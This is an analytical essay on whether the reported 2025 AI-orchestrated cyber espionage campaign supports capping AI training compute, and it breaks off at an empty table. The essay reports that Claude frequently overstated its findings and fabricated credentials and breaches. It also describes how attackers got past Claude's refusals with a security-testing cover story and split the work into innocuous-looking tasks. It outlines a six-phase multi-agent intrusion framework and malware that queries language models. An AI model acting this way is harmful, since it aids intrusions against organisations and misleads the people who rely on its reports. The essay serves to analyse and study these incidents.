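# AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Reported in 2025 as Evidence for Capping AI Capability

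## What a training cap is and why a hacking campaign bears on it

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to break into the networks of companies and government agencies. AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). That same month a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a draft treaty that would cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI model. If AI agents could already do most of a spy agency's hacking in September 2025, is that a reason to cap AI training, or would a cap come too late for this danger?

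A training cap is a rule that forbids training any model with more than a set amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above one threshold, approve and monitor runs in a band below it, and leave the smallest runs unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, which matters here because those include the ones hackers used in 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar limit called the "Compute Pause Button", which governments would enforce through licences and controls on the chip supply, or through mechanisms in the hardware.

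Scher and colleagues mainly fear that AI systems much more capable than people would escape human control. They list wide-scale cyberattacks among the lesser dangers that a halt would also reduce. But they say that people who don't worry about losing control might support a halt for such other reasons, and a real espionage campaign is an obvious candidate.

Governments have already set legal thresholds for training compute. Crossing one has so far brought duties for the developer, whereas crossing a cap would be illegal. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, secure it and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, the order named "enabling powerful offensive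 cyber operations" among the serious risks it was meant to address, and President Trump later revoked it.

### Counting training compute

An AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called parameters. During training, software runs the model on a large amount of data, usually text cut into word fragments called tokens, and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the data better. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or one multiplication. Compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second; the law journal article likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20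 FLOP.

For language models a short rule gives a decent estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

People often write it as 6ND. The research group Epoch AI explains the 6 in *Estimation*, its guide to filling in missing figures for its database of models. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and adds 4. If the developer goes through the same data several times, every pass counts. The formula counts only "active" parameters because some models use a design called a mixture of experts, which divides the parameters into blocks and uses only some of the blocks for any given token. Such a model can have an enormous number of parameters and still take fairly little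 computation to train.

The European Commission (2025) calculates the training compute of some real models in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so it used more, about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A model's size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it exceeds a cap. A developer could reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, by training a model with 10 billion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens.

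An inspector who knows nothing about the model can calculate the same number from the hardware by multiplying together the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their rated speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved in practice. With the Commission's figures for an Nvidia H100 (989 trillion FLOP per second, half of it achieved), 1,000 chips would reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks. The draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and a cluster of that size would need about four years to reach the ceiling, which is too long to be useful.

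Which calculations count depends partly on the definition. Most training has a large first phase, pretraining, followed by post-training, in which the developer refines the base model for particular uses. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. In 2024, when they wrote, fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and developers repeat it so often that re-measuring each version would be inconvenient. The EU counts all compute meant to make the model more capable before release. If a developer has a model generate 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100.

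### Why the limit falls on compute

A limit on capability would target what governments care about, but nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then somebody can steal it or publish it. Developers know roughly how much compute a model will need before they train it, because a big run ties up tens of thousands of chips and they have to budget for it. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, including those made before training is complete. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers use compute mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance.

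Outsiders can also check training compute. A company that rents out chips can see how much computation the chips did without seeing the customer's data or design. Compute is fairly hard to game, too. A developer might arrange for a model to do badly on a particular test, but Heim and Koessler point out that using less compute with the same method generally makes the model worse.

The drawback is that compute is only a loose stand-in for risk. More compute lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to go with more ability, and more ability tends to go with more risk. Heim and Koessler, who set out these steps, stress that none of the correlations is perfect. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training passed about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Risk also depends on who wants to attack and how well the victims defend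 themselves, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

Training methods also improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Some gains come faster. Around September 2024, developers found ways to make post-training more effective for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that this reduced the pretraining needed for the same performance roughly tenfold.

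For reasons like these, Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute thresholds, which is what a cap does. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that setting the cap too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low, so they set it low. They would also restrict research into better training algorithms, because otherwise models under the cap would keep improving.

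Other measures have now been proposed. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for shared safety standards based on perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss (Pachocki, 2026). Days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for agreed limits on how smart AI may get, with safeguards in place before each step up, as reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A commentator from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of the same compute (quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer was more reserved, noting in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing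 the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code, among other things (Kaplan, 2026). A cap based on pretraining loss would therefore leave out training that matters for hacking.

### What happens in an intrusion

Spying on a computer network usually has four stages. Attackers first choose targets and look for weaknesses by finding out which machines they can reach from outside, what software those machines run, and where that software has flaws. Then they break in, through a flaw or with a stolen password. The first machine they reach is seldom the one they want, so they move through the network, gathering more passwords and access keys and finding out which systems these open. Last, they sort through a large amount of data to find what is worth taking and copy it out. Anthropic divides the September 2025 campaign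 into six phases because it counts choosing targets and searching for weaknesses separately and adds a phase for keeping records for whoever takes over next.

Much of this work is patient and repetitive, and only a few steps require a decision. The autonomy share, the fraction of the work that AI did, therefore depends on what one counts. If AI does the repetitive work and people make every important decision, a count of actions will attribute most of the operation to AI.

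A chat model on its own does none of these things. It only produces text, so a person has to carry out its advice and report the result. An AI agent can carry out the steps itself. Software around the model lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line, returns the results to it and prompts it for the next step until the task is done or somebody stops it. Claude Code, the product the hackers misused, is an agent that Anthropic built for programmers.

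An attack framework is a further layer on top. An intrusion can run for days and touch many machines at once, so the framework splits it into small tasks and assigns them to separate copies of the model. It stores what each copy finds and tracks which stage the operation has reached, so that work can resume after a break. In the September 2025 campaign, the framework mostly used ordinary open-source programs for security testing. Anthropic found that the group's development effort went into connecting those programs to the model.

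Programmers can build that layer without training anything. Running many copies of a model at once takes compute, but a training cap does not count inference compute, which is the compute used to run a finished model. An operation's success therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the framework, the old tools and the people in charge, and a cap affects only the model's contribution.

### From a campaign to a cap

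Anyone who offers a hacking campaign as grounds for a training cap is relying on four claims:

1. The campaign happened as the developer described it.
2. The model gave the attackers real uplift: with it they could do things that they could not have done with existing tools.
3. The ability is dangerous enough to justify a limit on training.
4. A cap at the proposed level would withhold that ability from attackers.

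The developer starts with a large advantage in establishing whether the campaign happened as described, because it holds the logs of what people asked its model to do. But those logs cover only one company's product, and that company has a commercial interest in how the campaign is portrayed. Confirmation has to come from other sources: victims, government alerts, files that investigators recover from the attackers' servers, or indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can use to look for the same intruders.

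Even a perfect log cannot show how much uplift a model provided, because it records what the model did, not what the same people would have managed that month with the scanners and scripts they already had. Security practitioners who know those tools can give an informed opinion. Controlled tests can go further by giving different models the same task on a cyber range, a simulated network built for the purpose, although a range may lack the alert defenders of a real network.

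How dangerous the ability is depends on facts such as how many break-ins succeeded and what the attackers took, and on how one weighs those facts. Anthropic's position is that the abilities that help attackers are also crucial for defence, so the net effect matters most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a cap would have drawbacks, since it would prevent some useful AI from being built and would burden industry and financial markets. Incident reports can help people weigh the danger against these drawbacks, but they are not enough to settle whether a cap is justified.

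The claim that a cap would withhold the ability needs a different kind of evidence, most of it unrelated to any particular intrusion. This includes estimates of how much compute went into the models that attackers used, test results for models below the proposed cap, and some idea of how much post-training and a good framework can improve a weaker model. Open-weight models need separate attention because anyone can download and run them, and a developer cannot recall them. Stronger proof that a model on sale in 2025 was already dangerous makes it harder to argue that a limit on later training would prevent that danger, unless the cap is meant to withhold the next, more capable generation of attackers' tools.

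## Anthropic's report on the September 2025 campaign

Nearly everything the public knows about this campaign comes from Anthropic. On 13 November 2025 the company published a 13-page report and a post summarising it. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave journalists further details. In December Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath before two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. The hearing transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), contains facts about the detection and the attackers that the report omits.

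Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002. According to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for groups it has seen abusing AI.

### Detection and targets

In mid-September 2025 one of Anthropic's automated monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity, and staff began to investigate. Over the next ten days they worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Graham testified that Anthropic noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first attack activity it could confirm. The attackers may have operated for longer than two weeks, since the company was still finding and closing accounts during the investigation. When a congressman asked why detection had taken two weeks, Graham replied that the group had gone to great lengths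 to avoid it, hiding where its traffic came from and spreading the work across many accounts.

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic named none of them and confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), which broke the story, reported "as many as four", and VentureBeat reported four. Four would be about one target in eight. Some coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by describing a breach of at least 30 organisations, which is the number targeted.

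According to Anthropic, the few organizations the attackers got into included major technology companies and government agencies. The company told The Wall Street Journal that the attackers did not breach the US government, but it wouldn't say whether they had targeted any part of it. In some cases the hackers stole sensitive information. The report mentions passwords, system settings and proprietary data but gives no amounts, so it is hard to judge how much harm the campaign did.

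### How the attack framework worked

The attackers built a framework around Claude Code that ran many copies of the agent at once. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, but the attackers got around this by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. The copies used mostly open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which they accessed through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to other software. Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

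Anthropic's report leaves it unclear how much of the planning Claude did. One paragraph describes Claude as the orchestrator, which split each attack into tasks and gave them to other copies of itself. The next calls it an "execution engine" that carried out instructions, while the framework's own logic tracked progress and managed the move from one phase to the next. Both descriptions could be true of different parts of the system. If software written by people decided what came next, Claude mainly did small skilled tasks, and a weaker model in the same framework might have managed many of them. If Claude planned the attacks, the group depended on its more advanced abilities.

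Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system, and that people had to do it. After that, an operator entered a target and clicked a button. Anyone who wanted to repeat the campaign that autumn would therefore have needed skilled developers as well as access to a good model. Building a framework has since become less of an obstacle. In its 2026 report, Anthropic found that publicly available frameworks reproduce much of the original, and that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

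### The six phases

People did most of the work in the first phase, when they chose targets and entered them into the framework. The framework then had Claude work on several targets in parallel.

During reconnaissance, the second phase, Claude worked almost without guidance. It catalogued each target's systems, examined how they checked logins and looked for weaknesses, keeping a separate record for each target. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the victim's internal network and picked out the most valuable systems, including databases. According to Klein, Claude then had to stop, and a person reviewed its findings before the next step began.

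In the third phase, Claude searched for a flaw that the attackers could use. It tested the weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked that the code would work and wrote up the results. A human then had to approve using the code to break in. Anthropic gives timings for one such sequence, from the first scan to a first look around inside the victim's network. Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, and the human spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

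In the fourth phase, again with a person's authorisation, Claude collected passwords and other credentials from the victim's systems. It tried them elsewhere in the network and worked out what each one gave access to. People reviewed the stolen credentials and decided whether Claude could enter particularly sensitive systems.

Anthropic saw the most autonomy in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted data, looked for proprietary information and sorted its findings by their value to an intelligence service. In the report's other worked example, which comes from this phase, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours, and a human spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the final choice of data to take. The approval came surprisingly late, after Claude had already created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results.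 The human seems to have mainly decided what the group would keep, rather than whether Claude should take it.

The sixth phase was documentation, and Claude did all of it. Throughout the campaign it kept files on the systems it had found, the credentials it had stolen and the progress of each attack. Anthropic has evidence suggesting that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. If so, banning the accounts ended Claude's part in the operation but didn't necessarily remove the intruders from the victims' networks.

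### The claim that AI did 80 to 90 percent

Anthropic's best-known finding is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but the company has defined that work in different ways. The report applies the figure to "tactical" work and puts the human contribution at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". Anthropic's summary post applies it to the whole campaign. Graham's written statement treats it as a share of tasks, but in his spoken testimony he described it as a share of the work that had previously required humans. These shares could differ, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the figure.

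The human share of the work appears smaller in the two worked timings than in the headline figure of 10 to 20 percent. If the shortest human time goes with the shortest AI time, and the longest with the longest, people account for about 3 to 5 percent of the hours. Even pairing the longest human time, 20 minutes, with Claude's shortest, 2 hours, gives 14 percent. So the headline figure must either include human work outside these examples or measure something other than time.

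Graham also told the House Committee on Homeland Security that, by a preliminary estimate, Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator. Counting the operator, that would be ten workers out of eleven, or 91 percent, close to the top of the published range. But the estimate is a guess at how many people the group would otherwise have needed, and nobody tested it by having such a team attack the same targets. None of these figures appears to include the human effort of building the framework.

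Anthropic used the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity to infer how much of the work Claude did autonomously. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. It also took in far more data than it wrote out. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files itself, because explaining things to a human reader would have produced more text.

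The speed of the requests is good evidence that no person typed each one, but much weaker evidence that the AI did "80 to 90 percent" of the work. A simple script can also send several requests per second, so speed alone doesn't show which steps required judgement and which the framework repeated automatically. To calculate the percentage, Anthropic had to decide what counted as a unit of work and who had done it, and the report omits those decisions.

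Anthropic's post originally gave the attack's speed as "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November, a day after publication, the company corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original figure was hundreds of times too high. The corrected post still says human hackers could not match the speed, which is true of people working by hand but not of people using ordinary automated tools.

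Another figure often cited in coverage, four to six human decisions, comes from the post, not the report. Anthropic qualified it with "perhaps" and gave it per "hacking campaign", a term it uses for both the whole operation and the attack on a single target. If it means a single target here, 30 targets would have needed at most 180 decisions, and probably far fewer, since most attempts failed. Over three working weeks, 180 decisions would be 12 a day, a light load for one operator.

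The few decisions people made determined what the operation did: whom to attack, whether to break in, which stolen credentials to use and what to keep. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram where a person checks Claude's output or sends Claude back to do more. The House Committee on Homeland Security, which later questioned Graham, used the phrase "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" in the headline of its press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). That phrase fits the six phases better than the report's claim of a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

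### Where Claude failed

According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported obtaining credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as "critical discoveries". Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude would sometimes say it had got into an internal system when it hadn't, and that this was why people had to review its work. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

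The report gives no error rate, which makes the AI's 80 to 90 percent share of the work harder to interpret. If Anthropic was counting requests or tasks, the hours Claude spent on worthless credentials still added to that share, although they did nothing for the attackers. Errors also made more work for people. Anthropic writes that the operators had to validate all claimed results carefully, yet in its worked examples a human spends at most 20 minutes on several hours of Claude's output. Either those examples are of runs that went well, or the timings leave out much of the operators' checking.

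### Why Anthropic blames a Chinese state group

Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign, but its report gives almost no reasons for this. A New York Times article, which The Star reprinted as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), noted that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how it identified the hackers.

Klein and Graham later supplied some of the evidence. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers. He also thought its targets closely matched what China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. The logs showed people working mostly from nine to six, "like a standard bureaucrat", taking weekends off and seemingly stopping for a Chinese holiday. Graham told Congress much the same and added that the operators took lunch breaks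 at the usual times in China. He also cited technical evidence from the network the group used to disguise its access to Claude. Klein said there was further evidence he couldn't share.

The working hours are probably the weakest of these clues. China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and other places, and a group that wanted to pass for Chinese could keep Chinese office hours. A holiday is more specific, but neither Klein nor Graham said which one, so outsiders can't compare it with the dates of the campaign. Overlapping infrastructure would be stronger evidence, because other security companies keep records of the servers and methods that known groups have used. But they would need Anthropic's technical data to make the comparison, and Anthropic gave its indicators of compromise only to partners.

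China denied involvement. Asked about the report on 14 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless, and said that China opposes hacking and acts against it under the law (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). A spokesman for the Chinese Embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China. Neither official disputed any specific fact in Anthropic's account. Since China routinely rejects accusations of hacking, the denial is weak evidence either way.

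Later descriptions are a little more cautious than Anthropic's original. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, attributes the operation to a "likely China nexus" group. In September 2026 Anthropic called it a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". Anthropic gave no reason for the change and may not have meant to signal doubt.

For the debate about a cap, it matters more that the group was well resourced than that it was Chinese. Anthropic warns that less experienced groups can "now potentially" carry out attacks of this kind. The September campaign doesn't demonstrate that, because its operators could build a complex framework and recognise when Claude was wrong.

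### Which model the attackers used

Neither the report nor Graham's testimony names a model version. The report refers to "Claude" and "Claude Code" throughout. Each version took a different amount of compute to train, so this omission makes it harder to tell whether a training cap would have prevented the campaign.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of the company's models and their planned retirement dates, narrows the choice, as does a later edition of Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Customers could use these models in mid-September 2025:

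| Model | Version date | Status in mid-September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Active |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Active |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | Active |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | October 2024 | Active |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (two versions) | June and October 2024 | Due to retire in October 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | Active |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | Due to retire in January 2026 |

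The newest model at the time was Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released on 5 August and made available in Claude Code the same day, according to its *Claude Opus 4.1*. Sonnet 4.5 is dated 29 September, about two weeks after the detection, so the activity Anthropic first detected can't have come from that model.

The group most likely used one of the 2025 models. When Anthropic announced Opus 4 that May, it advertised the model for working independently on long coding tasks, and an attack framework needs much the same ability. The group may also have used several models, perhaps a cheaper one for routine scanning and a stronger one for writing code. Graham thought the attackers had probably chosen Claude for its coding and agentic abilities. He added that many models then available "could soon" conduct such an attack, which implies that in December 2025 he thought most of them could not yet.

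### How far a developer's own case report can go

Anthropic can establish from its logs that somebody used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, roughly when this happened, and which steps waited for a person's approval. Anthropic also had something to lose by publishing, because it was admitting that its safeguards had failed for up to two weeks and that its product had helped break into government agencies. A company would have little reason to invent such a story about itself, and Graham repeated the main points under oath.

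Logs are less reliable evidence of whether an intrusion succeeded. They include Claude's own account of its progress, and Claude frequently claimed successes that hadn't happened. Anthropic writes that it "validated" a handful of intrusions, so it evidently checked Claude's claims, but the report doesn't explain how. The best check would be to ask the victims. Anthropic did contact affected organisations, but the report doesn't include any victim's account.

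The logs also don't show what the attackers did elsewhere. If an operator tested stolen passwords by hand or discussed the next target with colleagues, that would not reach Anthropic's servers. The estimate that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the effort is therefore probably too low for the whole operation.

Uplift is harder still to establish. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attack demonstrated uplift for "dedicated, sophisticated groups", but his only comparison was the estimate of a ten-person team. Security specialists soon disputed how much of the work ordinary tools could have done.

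Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the report's advice that security teams adopt AI for defence, because it serves that market. In his testimony, Graham used the campaign to argue for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic already supported. This is a reason to want confirmation of the parts of the account that depend on the company's judgement, such as how much of the work the AI did on its own and who was behind the campaign, though it does not make the account false.

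Other accounts that repeat Anthropic's report don't confirm it. The House committee's press release relies on the report, and MITRE cites it for almost every technique in its entry. Some retellings have added details. VentureBeat, for example, says the report states that traditional campaigns needed "10-15 skilled operators" and "months of preparation", but neither phrase is in the report.

Anthropic wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models", but acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude. Checking this claim would require evidence from other developers about how attackers were using their models.

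## Other 2025 reports from AI developers

Anthropic thought that attackers were probably using other companies' models in similar ways. Google and OpenAI also published accounts of misuse in 2025, as Anthropic had in August. In most of these cases, a model wrote code, fixed bugs or drafted emails for people who then carried out the attack themselves. Only an extortion campaign from that summer is comparable to the September operation, and Anthropic has described the AI's role in that campaign in two rather different ways.

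### The extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a cybercriminal it calls GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to break into networks, steal data and threaten to publish it. In about a month, the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

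The criminal used Claude at every stage of the operation. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped collect credentials, disguised malware to get it past antivirus programs, and sorted the stolen records. Because the goal was extortion rather than espionage, Claude also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes.

The setup was much simpler than the September framework. The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions containing preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. The September group later used a similar pretext. If one person could attack this many organisations with a coding agent and a text file, some of the danger didn't depend on skilled developers building a framework. But Anthropic doesn't say how experienced the criminal was, so it is hard to tell how much of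 the campaign they could have managed without Claude Code.

Anthropic described human involvement in GTG-2002 differently in August and November. In August it wrote that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take. Jacob Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", in an interview quoted by OODA Loop. In November, comparing this case with the newer one, Anthropic wrote that humans had been "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". Claude could have carried out each step while a person kept telling it what to do next, but it is harder to reconcile a human directing operations with Claude making the strategic decisions. Anthropic did not publish the share of the work that Claude did autonomously in GTG-2002, so the 80 to 90 percent it reported for the September campaign can't be compared with an earlier figure.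 The judgement that the second campaign was an escalation comes from Anthropic, the only company that has seen both sets of logs.

The harm is also somewhat unclear. Anthropic describes stolen medical, financial and government records, but "potentially affecting" leaves open how many of the 17 organisations lost data, and the company doesn't say whether anyone paid a ransom. It labels the ransom notes and instruction file it reproduces as simulated, so outsiders can't match the originals to a victim.

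### Nine months against Vietnam

The same August report includes a one-page account of a Chinese group that used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese critical infrastructure. Claude helped the group write scanning tools, improve its password-cracking methods, adapt code for gaining greater control of machines, and plan how to move through networks. Anthropic says Claude served as technical adviser, code developer, security analyst and operational consultant. People ran the campaign, and they already had expertise in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases.

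The group used Claude's help with 12 of the 14 "tactics" in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods. Each tactic is a goal, such as getting into a network or stealing data, so the group consulted Claude about nearly every part of its work. The count doesn't measure how much of the work Claude did, because a group could reach 12 by asking one question about each of 12 goals.

Anthropic says only that the group "appears to have compromised" major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Its attribution is also cautious, based on the group's methods, use of Chinese and choice of targets, which Anthropic considers consistent with a Chinese state operation.

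A nine-month campaign described in August 2025 must have begun by about November 2024. If the group used Claude from the start, its first few months of help came from models released in 2024, before Claude Code existed. A skilled team could evidently get useful advice without the newest models. The two campaigns in which Claude carried out attacks both came later.

### Malware that calls a language model

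Google can find AI misuse both in its logs of Gemini use and in the malware its security analysts study, which may come from attacks that don't involve Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published on 5 November, describes malware that, while running, sends requests to a language model.

The most important example is PROMPTSTEAL, a malicious program disguised as an image generator. Google found APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using it against Ukraine in June 2025. While the victim used the program, it sent fixed requests to a model for commands to gather information about the computer and copy documents. It then ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers.

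PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model developed by Alibaba Cloud (The Hacker News, 2025). Google Threat Intelligence Group and MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), which uses the Ukrainian investigators' name for the malware, identify the same model. PROMPTSTEAL accessed it through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models, probably with stolen access tokens.

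Qwen's contribution was small. The attackers wrote the requests in advance and sent the malware from other people's compromised email accounts. A programmer could have put the same few commands directly into the program, as is normal for malware. The attackers may have wanted concealment more than skill. An expert interviewed by Assured Intelligence (2025) explained that this type of malware doesn't carry the code for its malicious actions, because a chatbot supplies it later. PROMPTSTEAL is good evidence that a state group used an open-weight model in a real attack, but it gives little reason to think such a model could run an attack itself.

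The evidence that the attack happened is unusually strong because the targeted country published its own account. No target has done so for either of the campaigns reported by Anthropic in which Claude carried out the attacks. Ukraine's national computer emergency response team found the malware after reports of suspicious emails to government officials on 10 July. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the Ukrainian agency that oversees the team, links it to APT28 with "moderate confidence". Neither the Ukrainian notice nor Google's report gives the number of infected machines or the amount of data stolen.

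The PROMPTFLUX malware, which Google found in early June, was meant to have Gemini repeatedly rewrite its code so that antivirus programs wouldn't recognise it. In the samples Google examined, its author had switched off the function that would have installed the new code. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and couldn't compromise a victim's device or network. It didn't attribute the malware to any known group, although the file names suggested a financial motive. Google disabled the associated accounts and other assets.

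Google described these discoveries as "a new operational phase of AI abuse", a broad claim to base on five programs. It had seen three of them in real operations, and one of those, FRUITSHELL, contains text meant to get past AI security tools but doesn't use a model to attack anyone. PROMPTLOCK, one of the two experimental programs, came from a university laboratory. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that the security firm ESET at first mistook the researchers' prototype for an active threat. Tony Gee, a security consultant, told Assured Intelligence that Google's discoveries were "pretty minor". Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout was more impressed, because the programs showed AI being used during an attack and not only to prepare for one.

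Google's logs contain nothing like the September campaign. Groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea used Gemini for tasks from researching targets to stealing data, and Google Threat Intelligence Group repeatedly describes the benefit as productivity rather than new capability. Productivity gains can still help an attacker. One suspected Chinese group got help with cloud systems it didn't know well, which may have widened the range of networks the group could attack. Using a hosted model also exposed an Iranian group, which gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key. This helped Google disrupt the group's campaign. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described productivity gains for the last quarter of 2025.

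### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's June 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covers users whose infrastructure was related to two Chinese hacking groups, APT5 and APT15. They asked ChatGPT to fix scripts, configure servers, improve scanning software and help with a password-guessing program. Several looked up public information about US military networks and satellite communications. OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave them abilities they couldn't have got from public sources.

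One of these users was researching a more ambitious system, in which ChatGPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek would read the results of a network scan, propose commands, read the output and propose more. This is the basic loop of an AI agent, and the September framework did much the same on a larger scale. OpenAI reports only research and some scripts, with no sign of an attack that used them. Still, at least one other China-linked hacker was working on the same idea months before Anthropic detected GTG-1002.

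The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who opened a new ChatGPT account for each small improvement to the code and then abandoned that account. OpenAI judged the malware's abilities "not particularly novel" and saw no wide distribution.

In October, a second edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described three more hacking cases. Accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminals worked on tools for stealing credentials and controlling computers remotely. Korean-language users developed malware and drafted phishing emails. These users' behaviour was consistent with that of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI couldn't independently confirm the link. A Chinese-language group whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks wrote phishing emails in several languages and debugged its malware. OpenAI considered this group competent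 but unsophisticated. For example, it discussed the finer points of encryption with ChatGPT and then used a simple fixed key.

OpenAI again found "no evidence of new tactics" or of novel offensive abilities. Its models refused openly malicious requests, so the Russian-speaking developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. The September attackers exploited the same weakness by giving Claude small tasks that each looked legitimate.

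### Pattern or exception

| Actor | Model | Stages covered | Who directed the work | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
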